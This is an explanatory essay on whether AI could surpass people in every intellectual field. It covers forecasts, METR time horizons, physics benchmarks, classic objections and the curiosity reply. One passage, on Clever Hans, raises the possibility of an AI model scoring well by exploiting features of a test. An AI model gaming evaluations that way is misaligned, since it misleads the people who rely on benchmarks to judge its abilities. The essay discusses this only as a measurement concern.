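# Whether AI could outdo people in every intellectual field, and what the argument that people would stay useful rests on

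## What it would mean to be outdone in every intellectual field

Full overtaking would mean that artificial intelligence (AI) does every kind of intellectual work better than the best person at it, including proving theorems, diagnosing illness, writing novels, running a company and choosing which questions deserve research. AI passed the best people at chess long ago. Many AI researchers expect it to pass them in everything else within decades, and some expect this within a few years. Whether people would still be useful then is a separate question. Several arguments that they would be are based on human curiosity, human judgement, the need for somebody to check and decide, the tasks that AI does badly, the economics of trade, and the wish for work done by people.

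### The scenario from Good to Bostrom

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make", as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. In another quote from that collection, Good credited the machine with speed and accuracy at routine calculation but wrote that "man has the advantage in imagination". People would lose that advantage too if machines outdid them in every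 intellectual field.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined a superintelligence, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. The word "virtually" matters because people might go on contributing in the few exempt domains. Full overtaking allows no exempt domains and requires AI to be better than the best person in each one. It is otherwise less demanding than Good's definition, because AI doesn't have to be far better, and one system may lead in law while another leads in chemistry.

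### What "subpar in every domain" leaves open

In conversation the scenario is often reduced to an ambiguous phrase like "people will be subpar in every domain". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, noted that a phrase such as "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions, and that these details can decide whether the claim holds. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that score task performance, and not under those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

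Being outdone by AI could mean that it beats the average person or that it beats the best one, and the difference matters. Most people are not the best at anything, so someone already does each intellectual task better than they do. They keep their jobs largely because the better person is busy or expensive. Their situation would be new if AI beat even the best people, or if an AI that beat everyone but the best were cheap and always available.

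"Every domain" can also mean each field separately or all of them at once. People overtaken by machines in one field can move to another, but if machines overtake people in all of them, there is no other intellectual field to move to.

Good's definition leaves out price, which the definitions used by economists and forecasters usually include. An AI that drafted better contracts than any lawyer, but at a hundred times the lawyer's fee, would win on quality and still leave most lawyers in work.

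The remaining choice is whether to include physical work. Good wrote only of intellectual activities, and the definition of full overtaking is also limited to them. If robots lag behind, AI could outdo people in every kind of thinking while plumbers, nurses and cooks remained better at manual work. By contrast, the central question in some well-known surveys covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones, as the blogger thezvi stressed in *AI Impacts Survey*.

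The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) settles most of these points. The system must be for sale and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. This falls well short of outdoing people in every intellectual field, because AGI in this sense could arrive while the top tenth of professionals still beat it and while it still could not do one office task in ten.

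### What researchers have forecast

Researchers' forecasts have shifted a lot in a few years, though not steadily. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, which has polled researchers who publish at the leading AI venues since 2016. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption.

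In the 2016 round, the combined forecast of 352 respondents gave even odds by 2061. In 2022, the date was 2059 according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), or 2060 in a later calculation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a much earlier date. The combined forecast of the 2,778 researchers who responded in 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027 and even odds by 2047.

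The wording of the question changed the answers even more than the passage of time did. AI Impacts asked some participants about tasks and others when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 round, the even-odds date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the later date to economic deployment, which takes longer than capability. But the occupation question was also only about what machines "could" do. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Only 15% of the researchers approached in 2023 took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which also describes steps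 to limit the resulting bias.

In a newer round in 2024, AI Impacts polled 1,580 researchers and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* under the heading "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. That date already looks far too late. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), though formal validation of the result could take several years.

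In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel about AGI, using the institute's own definition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, gave 2047. The experts' date of 2050 doesn't show that forecasts have moved later since the earlier survey's 2047, because that survey asked a different group a different question.

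These dates may be too late. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take people about 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. But forecasting a benchmark is much easier than forecasting when AI will overtake people completely. The date when AI leads in *every* field depends on the field where it does worst, and fast average progress is weak evidence about that field.

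The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The biggest influence on their forecast was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI progress at Anthropic now runs at about twice its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now think it has. Progress was faster than they expected, but the surprise also showed that their model had been wrong, which is a reason to treat the new dates with caution.

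People inside the AI companies lean the same way. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), over half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of the work they do now, compared with 5% of US workers generally. Shengjia Zhao, one of 1,171 company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that the leading labs are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. These employees see AI systems before the public does, but they also work for firms whose value depends on such expectations.

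### Four senses of "useful"

If the forecasts come true, whether people are still useful depends on which of at least four meanings of "useful" we use. A person may make the result better than it would be without them. A person may earn a wage because somebody is willing to pay for their work. A decision may need a person's authority before it takes effect, whoever did the thinking. And other people may value work simply because a person did it.

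A school trip shows how these can exist separately. The teacher has planned the day, and a parent has to sign the consent form. The signature doesn't improve the trip or earn the parent anything, but the child can't go without it. If the parent comes along and the child enjoys the company, the child values that company for its own sake, and would still value it if a museum guide knew more than the parent about every object in the building.

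Full overtaking means that AI does the work better, which does not by definition settle any of the four. A weaker proofreader can catch a stronger writer's slips, but only experiments can show whether people could do the same for a superior AI. Wages depend on prices as well as quality, and authority depends on law and custom. Good's remark about the last invention concerns only the improvement of results. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, as in jury service, so its dates leave out much of what people might still do by right or by preference.

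The philosopher Sasha Mudd, writing in Prospect, set aside the economic worries and asked whether a fully automated society would be worth wanting even if the move to it went smoothly and harmed nobody. Mudd's answer is based on learning, which people value apart from anything it produces, because working things out for oneself builds character and independence of mind. If this is right, people would still have a reason to study mathematics after AI had surpassed them at it, but this would not be a reason for anyone to pay them.

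### Some terms from economics

The argument about wages uses three economic terms. A head chef may cook better than anyone else in the kitchen and also wash dishes faster. The chef then has an absolute advantage in both jobs, meaning the chef can produce more, or better, in the same time. But for every hour the chef spends washing dishes, the restaurant loses an hour of the chef's cooking. That loss is the opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by using time for one thing instead of another. The kitchen porter gives up much less by washing dishes, and so has a comparative advantage in it despite being slower. Computing power also has opportunity costs, since a machine working on one problem is not working on another.

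AI can be a complement to human work or a substitute for it. A complement makes another thing more valuable, as the spread of computers did for software, while a substitute makes it less valuable because it can take its place. AI that drafts reports quickly may be a complement to the editor who improves them and a substitute for the junior employee who used to write them. If it learns to edit, it becomes a substitute for the editor too.

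The main replies to the worry that people would stop being useful rely on different senses of "useful," so one reply can be right without supporting the others.

| Reply | What it holds | Sense of "useful" it defends |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | People will supply the questions worth asking | Improves the result |
| Judgement | People will choose better, or have the standing to choose | Improves the result, or authorises the decision |
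| Checking and authorising | Somebody must check what AI does and answer for it | Improves the result by checking, authorises by signing off |
| Gaps in what AI can do | Some part of the work will always need a person | Improves the result, and earns a wage by doing so |
| Comparative advantage | AI has better things to do than some of the work people can do | Earns a wage |
| Human work for its own sake | People want a person to have done it | Valued for its own sake, and earns a wage where somebody pays for that |

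## The case that AI will overtake people in every field

The case for complete overtaking is older than any of the systems that now seem to bear it out, and it begins with the brain. In its strongest form it has four steps:

1. The brain is a physical system, and human thought is something it does.
2. No known law of nature prevents a different physical system from doing the same work.
3. Engineers can copy machines, speed them up and enlarge them, and nobody can do this with a brain. Machines that drew level with people would therefore pull ahead.
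4. People have named one ability after another that machines would never have, and machines have gone on to acquire many of them. The rest will probably follow.

The evidence that thought is physical is very strong. Anaesthetics, which are ordinary chemicals, stop thought altogether. A stroke in a particular part of the brain can leave someone able to write but unable to read what they have just written. The argument that AI will overtake people concerns only what thinking produces, such as a proof or a diagnosis, so it does not depend on whether physics can explain conscious experience, which some philosophers doubt.

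The claim that no law of nature prevents this is weaker, because failing to find an obstacle doesn't prove that none exists. Still, brains evolved without anyone understanding how thought works. As far as physicists know, a computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical process, including those in a brain, as accurately as anyone likes. The physicist David Deutsch accepts this but denies that a machine could surpass people in kind.

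AI models can be copied and run at high speed, but it is an inference that this would make them better than people in every field. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor goes through about two billion cycles. A trained AI model is a file, so a company with enough hardware can run thousands of copies of its best one, whereas each new surgeon takes more than a decade to train. But a thousand copies of a mediocre novelist would mostly produce mediocre novels. Extra speed and copies improve the work only if something can pick out the good attempts.

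The last step combines a historical record with a prediction. Researchers have measured the recent part of that record in some detail.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. An agent is an AI model equipped with tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the standard version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is *h*, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*.

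Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest figures in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On METR's usual 50% measure, this means the models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. The models don't necessarily work for a week themselves, and they may fail at some shorter tasks.

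The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. At the current rate it grows tenfold each year, so if the trend held, AI would reach tasks that take a person a full working year in about two years.

Horizons this long are uncertain, partly because timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Human times in the November set are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal. The margins of error can be very wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon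 would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would turn a horizon of 10 hours into about 4 or 23 hours.

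Each doubling of the time a task takes people may also not make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't undermine the recent growth, because that took place well above 30 minutes.

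### Calculations in theoretical physics

Software is only one field, and it suits AI unusually well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on theoretical physics, using 50 unpublished research problems contributed by specialists, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. One problem starts from a published five-dimensional calculation about a relative of the black hole and asks for the equivalent result in four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, taking care at the points where terms in them become infinite. The problem took one of that paper's authors about a day.

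OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of under $3. It got 46 right without web search. Several of its correct answers had looked wrong until the specialists rechecked and found errors in their own solutions. The only problem it missed, which no other agent solved, asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. Less than two years earlier, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that the research-level problems in a different collection were "mostly unsolved".

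Chandra and colleagues described their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends a known result by known methods. They ran each agent only once on each version of the test. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so answers may have leaked to the companies that train the models. The test also scores only the final answer, which can be right even if the argument is unsound. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which AI must derive published results and then extend them to altered conditions, still reports that AI leaves out arguments and makes mistakes in theoretical structure as well as in algebra.

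A calculation also comes late in physics research, after someone has chosen a theory and found a good question to ask about it. Chandra and colleagues asked agents for new problems. In their experience, the agents dwelt on details that physicists find uninteresting and were bad at replacing a problem that proved too hard with an easier one of equal interest. They did not measure either weakness, and they noted that other researchers may have had different experiences. Their measurements support the narrower claim that the best AI now matches world experts at well-defined calculations across many specialties, which no single physicist can do.

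### The AI effect and the "god of the gaps"

When a machine masters an ability, people often stop treating it as a sign of intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, gave the example of chess, which many people considered a good measure of intelligence until programs beat the masters by mechanically searching through possible moves. The Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, also lost credibility as a measure of intelligence after language models effectively passed it.

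Changing the test is sometimes reasonable. Chess programs played superbly but could do nothing else, so skill at chess turned out to be poor evidence of wider ability. But the AI effect concerns what counts as intelligence. AI would overtake people by doing the work better, as chess computers already do against grandmasters, even if people denied that it was really thinking.

Klowden, who studies art, and Tao, a mathematician, warned against what they called a "god of the gaps" defence of human ability. The phrase comes from theology, where it describes believers who rest their case for God on what science can't yet explain, and so lose ground with every discovery. Klowden and Tao applied it to the view that human thought has a special status that no machine could share, however well the machine performed. They argued that as AI improves, this view risks shrinking to a list of things AI can't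 do yet. Such a list can quickly become outdated. Their paper describes deep mathematical conjectures as still out of reach of a fully autonomous AI, but by October AI agents had solved several important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

Klowden and Tao listed the belief that AI will soon supersede every human mental ability as one of three "straw-man" extremes. They preferred a view modelled on Copernicus, in which human and artificial intelligence belong to the same category and neither is at the centre.

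The failed predictions about what machines could never do don't prove that machines will acquire every remaining ability. Physicists have broken the record for the lowest temperature many times, but they will never reach absolute zero. The abilities that machines have already acquired are also a biased sample, because engineers succeed first where their methods work best. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes it easier to train AI by rewarding success. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

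But the temperature record has a limit because of the laws of thermodynamics. If intellectual work has a limit that people can cross and machines can't, there should be a reason for it, and several thinkers have tried to give one.

### Gödel's theorem and embodied skill

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas used mathematical logic to argue that no computer could be equivalent to a human mind. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that for any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply) that is strong enough for arithmetic, there is a statement *G* that in effect means "*G* can't be proved in this system." The system can't prove *G*, so *G* is true. Lucas argued that every computer amounts to such a system, and that a person can see that its *G* is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind*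 (1989) and suggested that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no computer could simulate.

The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that people see only that *G* is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, a person would have to know that the system is consistent. Nobody is in a position to know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Human reasoning may itself be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it.

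Even if Lucas were right, it would make little difference to useful work. A person might recognise the truth of one specially constructed sentence while the machine was better than every mathematician at proving every theorem anyone cared about. Alan Turing observed in 1950 that someone who outwits one machine in this way has not outwitted all machines at once. Penrose's conjecture would rule out ordinary computers, but not a machine built to use the same physics as the brain.

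By contrast, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on know-how that people acquire by living in the world with a body, and that nobody could write it all down as rules. An experienced nurse, for example, may notice that a patient is deteriorating before being able to say what has changed. AI researchers at the time mostly wrote programs that followed explicit rules.

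Dreyfus was largely right about rule-based programs, but today's models learn from examples rather than from written rules. They have also picked up a great deal of practical knowledge from text, without having bodies. Bodily experience may still be valuable in some intellectual work, such as judging whether a building will be pleasant to live in, but machines could gain some of it from robots and sensors. Dreyfus therefore gives a good reason to expect slow progress in some fields, but not a reason why progress must stop.

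### Uneven ability and weak measurement

A more modest objection is that machines could overtake people, but the measurements don't show it happening everywhere. METR's November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own use, and Faisal reported that METR's staff found none of them good enough. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses may be temporary, because a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". But METR had too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve.

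Results from inside the AI companies also fall well short of the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons at 80% success on the companies' real work. These were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google, according to Faisal. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours. The gap may exist because an employee's request often leaves out necessary knowledge of the project, while a benchmark task has to be self-contained. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend had implied. This slower growth is a more serious problem for early forecasts than the gap, because at a tenfold increase each year AI would close even a 41-fold gap in under 20 months.

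The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that researchers have adequate ways to measure machine cognition. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she described AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and proposed adapting the methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals. The interview also includes the story of Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. A psychologist eventually worked out that the horse was stopping in response to tiny unconscious movements by the people watching. It could not calculate, and it failed when nobody in sight knew the answer.

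An AI model could likewise score well by exploiting some feature of a test. The usual safeguard is to set problems that are really new, as Chandra and colleagues tried to do. A model that keeps solving those is useful for such problems whether or not it reasons as people do. Mitchell's objection matters more when someone extrapolates from the test to other work. A person who can do advanced physics can almost certainly plan a simple experiment, but nobody knows how far such expectations hold for a machine that works differently.

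Bad measurement can also hide an AI's ability. Because of the specialists' mistakes, several of Astra's correct answers would have counted as wrong if nobody had checked again. Experts who re-graded AI answers for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found faulty evaluations. They also found that leading benchmarks were close to saturation, so the best models had almost no room left to improve their scores.

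### Possible, likely and near

"AI will overtake people in every field" can mean that this is possible, likely, or going to happen soon. The evidence that it is possible is much better than the evidence that it is likely or will happen soon.

Thought is physical, and there is no known barrier to AI overtaking people in every field, so the case that it could happen is strong. That doesn't show that it will happen. Airlines, for example, stopped flying passengers faster than sound in 2003, after almost three decades, even though it was still possible.

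Anyone who thinks AI is likely to overtake people has to believe that progress will extend to work that computers can't easily check, and that people will keep funding and permitting that progress. The claim also covers every field, which makes it less likely to be true. If there were 20 difficult fields and AI had an independent 95% chance of overtaking people in each, it would have only about a 36% chance of doing so in all 20. The real chances aren't independent, because the same advance in AI often helps in many fields. This makes overtaking people in all of them more likely than the calculation suggests, but it also means that one persistent weakness, such as poor judgement, could hold AI back in many fields.

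The claim that AI will soon overtake people depends most on recent trends, and therefore on the most disputed measurements. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. AI would then have overtaken people in only one occupation. For the others to follow quickly, the self-improvement that Good described would have to extend to every kind of work, including work whose results nobody can reliably score.

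## The reply that people will supply the curiosity

One reply to the idea that AI could outdo people in every intellectual field is that machines may find the answers but people will supply the curiosity. This can mean that people want to know things and machines don't, that people ask better questions, or that a question is worth answering only if people care about the answer. These are claims about motive, ability and value, and one can be true without the others. For instance, a machine with no desires might still ask excellent questions.

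A popular version, Ness Labs' *Human Curiosity in the Age of AI*, combines all three. It contrasts people, who value knowledge for its own sake, with AI, which looks for practical solutions to well-defined problems. Its examples include Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who in 1965 investigated a persistent background noise in their radio telescope and found that it was a remnant of the Big Bang. But the article also describes most such arguments as attempts at reassurance, and concedes that "AI may not need human curiosity at all".

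### Whether machines need to want to know

Motive clearly matters in people. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, Deutsch gives the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it, even though nothing about his brain prevents him. Some of Deutsch's relatives, who had to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. If motive decides what able people learn, a machine without motives might never look beyond its instructions. If told to record signals from the sky, it might have filtered out Penzias and Wilson's noise as a nuisance.

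This would keep people useful only if wanting to know affects the result and nothing else can do the same job. Computer scientists have been working on substitutes since at least 1991. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The reward usually comes from outside, like the score in a video game. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, added a reward that the agent earns by being wrong about what will happen next:

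*r* = (*η*/2) ‖*φ̂* − *φ*‖²

Here *φ* is a list of numbers describing the situation after the agent has acted, and *φ̂* is the agent's forecast of that list. The double bars stand for the distance between the two, and *η* scales the reward. The agent gets the most reward where its forecasts are worst. It also learns from its mistakes, so it stops getting reward from a place once it can predict what happens there.

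Suppose *η* is 1 and one number describes the situation, 1 if a door is open and 0 if it is shut. An agent that has never pressed the button beside the door forecasts 0. It presses the button, the door opens, and the reward is ½ × (0 − 1)² = 0.5. Next time it forecasts 0.8, and the reward is only ½ × (0.8 − 1)² = 0.02. Soon pressing the button brings almost no reward, and the agent does better by trying something else.

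Suppose the same agent is in front of a television showing static, where each dot is black (0) or white (1) at random. The best forecast for any dot is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so each dot gives a reward of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 at every step, forever. A screen with 1,000 dots gives 125 per step. No door gives as much, so the agent stays and watches the static. Pathak and colleagues took the television example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and added their own, in which an agent never loses interest in leaves moving in the breeze. They called this an "artificial curiosity trap".

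In 1991, Schmidhuber had suggested rewarding learning progress instead of error. In the example, the reward for the button would be 0.48 when the error term fell from 0.5 to 0.02, while the static would give no reward because its error never falls. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a practical way to compute learning progress. They instead trained part of the agent to work out which action it had just taken from the situations before and after. That part doesn't need to track leaves or static, because they don't help with this task. The agent might still get stuck if it held the television's remote control, because its own actions would then change the picture. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022), a survey of the field, describes another method for unpredictable environments, which rewards the variance of the agent's prediction errors.

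Pathak and colleagues' agent got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. It then explored later levels much faster than an agent starting from scratch. This is a long way from discovering the remains of the Big Bang, and the agent need not have felt anything. But it looked for what it could not yet predict without being told what to find, which is the part of curiosity that affects results.

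Machines may also need motivation less than people do. Hall needs a strong wish to learn Mandarin because the work would take years that Hall would rather spend on something else. An AI model has no such reluctance to overcome, and a laboratory can instruct it to follow up every unexplained signal. Only people may well want to know things. Their curiosity would then still be valuable to them, as Mudd argued about learning, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the research.

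### Children, libraries and experiments

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has made the best-developed case that people can discover things in a way that current AI can't. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) grouped large models with earlier ways of passing on information and rejected the idea that they are intelligent agents. Gopnik often compares them to print or a library. According to a John Templeton Foundation account of one of her talks, she also compares them to the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from stones, but the soup is good because of the carrots, onions and chicken that villagers add. She prefers this story to the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control. She used both stories again in The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026).

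Children also learn from other people, but they learn some things directly from the world. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded in October 2025, Gopnik described a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged it, turned it over, and did almost everything except eat it. Gopnik thinks that a lot of science starts like this, and that scientists often write the grant proposal after they have tried things out. She compares childhood to the early stage of simulated annealing, a search method in which a computer first makes large random jumps between possible solutions and later makes small improvements, which is mostly what adults do.

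Early language models did badly on tests of this ability. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, asked what someone could use to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices included a coffee lid, which goes with coffee but doesn't help, and a plant pot, which does. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in 85% of such problems and adults in 96%, while the models did much worse and tended to choose objects like the lid. The models also struggled to work out which blocks light up a machine called a "blicket detector" when placed on it, though four-year-olds did so by experimenting.

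Newer models give quite different results. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), which Gopnik co-wrote, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues let adults and AI models choose their own tests on a similar machine with four objects. Sometimes any one of the right objects switched the machine on, and sometimes it needed all of them together, a rule that is harder to discover.

| | Found the easy rule and the objects | Found the hard rule and the objects | Average tests when successful on the hard rule |
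|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| Six best adults | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 8.5 |

The best people searched more efficiently than any model, as Samiei and colleagues emphasised, but the researchers had selected those people for their perfect scores. GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, beat the ordinary adult on the hard rule by 92% to 67%. The other five models each succeeded in 1 to 15 of their 24 attempts at that rule. No children took part, so children may still have an advantage. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models shared adults' bias towards the easy rule and lacked young children's openness to the hard one.

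Working out how a toy with four objects works is not much like science, and Gopnik has set a higher standard. She told the economist Tyler Cowen that she would be impressed if AI systems designed experiments that revealed something nobody around them knew. Cowen replied that they already did this in biology. Gopnik was unconvinced and pointed to robotics, where machines still have trouble doing what two-year-olds do all day. AI has since solved open mathematical problems. These don't meet her standard, because a proof doesn't require an experiment on the world, but they do count against comparing AI to a library, since no library contained the proofs.

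### Tests of research ideas

A more direct way to test who asks better questions is to compare research proposals from people and AI. In the best-known attempt, Chenglei Si and colleagues recruited over 100 researchers in 2024 for a blind comparison. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes the method. An AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The judges found the AI's ideas more novel than the experts', but ideas that seem novel on paper may fail when someone tests them.

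Si and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in 2025, in which 43 researchers each carried out one idea assigned at random. The 24 AI ideas took an average of 94 hours each, and the 19 human ideas 113 hours. When 58 reviewers judged the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from, the AI's lead narrowed, as Zhong, Xu and colleagues noted in *IdeaTaste* (2026). The researchers had changed only about three experimental details per project, so they probably did not spoil the AI's ideas. The lead more likely narrowed because reviewers could see whether each idea had worked, instead of having to guess from a proposal.

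The models in those experiments are now out of date, and researchers have since begun to compare ideas in bulk. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers and identified a few earlier studies that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine AI models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from the need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Human researchers more often set out to explain or measure something.

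Some of this difference may come from the instructions, because Chen and colleagues told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which invites ideas that join them. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while the AI ideas were first attempts. On an automatic rating of how precisely each idea identified an obstacle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 out of 3 and the human papers 2.56. So the best models' ideas can be as specific as human ones even though they are less varied.

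Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI could anticipate where research would go. They gave AI agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. They split each idea into five parts, such as the problem and the proposed approach, and measured how many parts of the human papers also appeared in AI proposals. Human papers don't overlap much with each other, so they scored the agents relative to that overlap. The agents reached 18% of it, and making the group of agents up to 17 times larger did not close the gap.

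This is weaker evidence than it first appears that people ask better questions. The agents' proposals agreed with the human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. The agents were therefore better at finding questions than at working out how to answer them, which is the opposite of what the curiosity reply predicts. The experiment also used several small or older models. One of them, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025, matched more human ideas than some much newer models, so the score may not be a good measure of what the strongest AI can do.

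There is also little sign that finding questions is a separate ability that won't improve as AI does. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals, and models that did well on one quality, such as novelty, nearly always did well on the others. The paper's explanation is that good ideas depend on general reasoning ability. Another possibility is that experts who like a proposal tend to rate everything about it highly.

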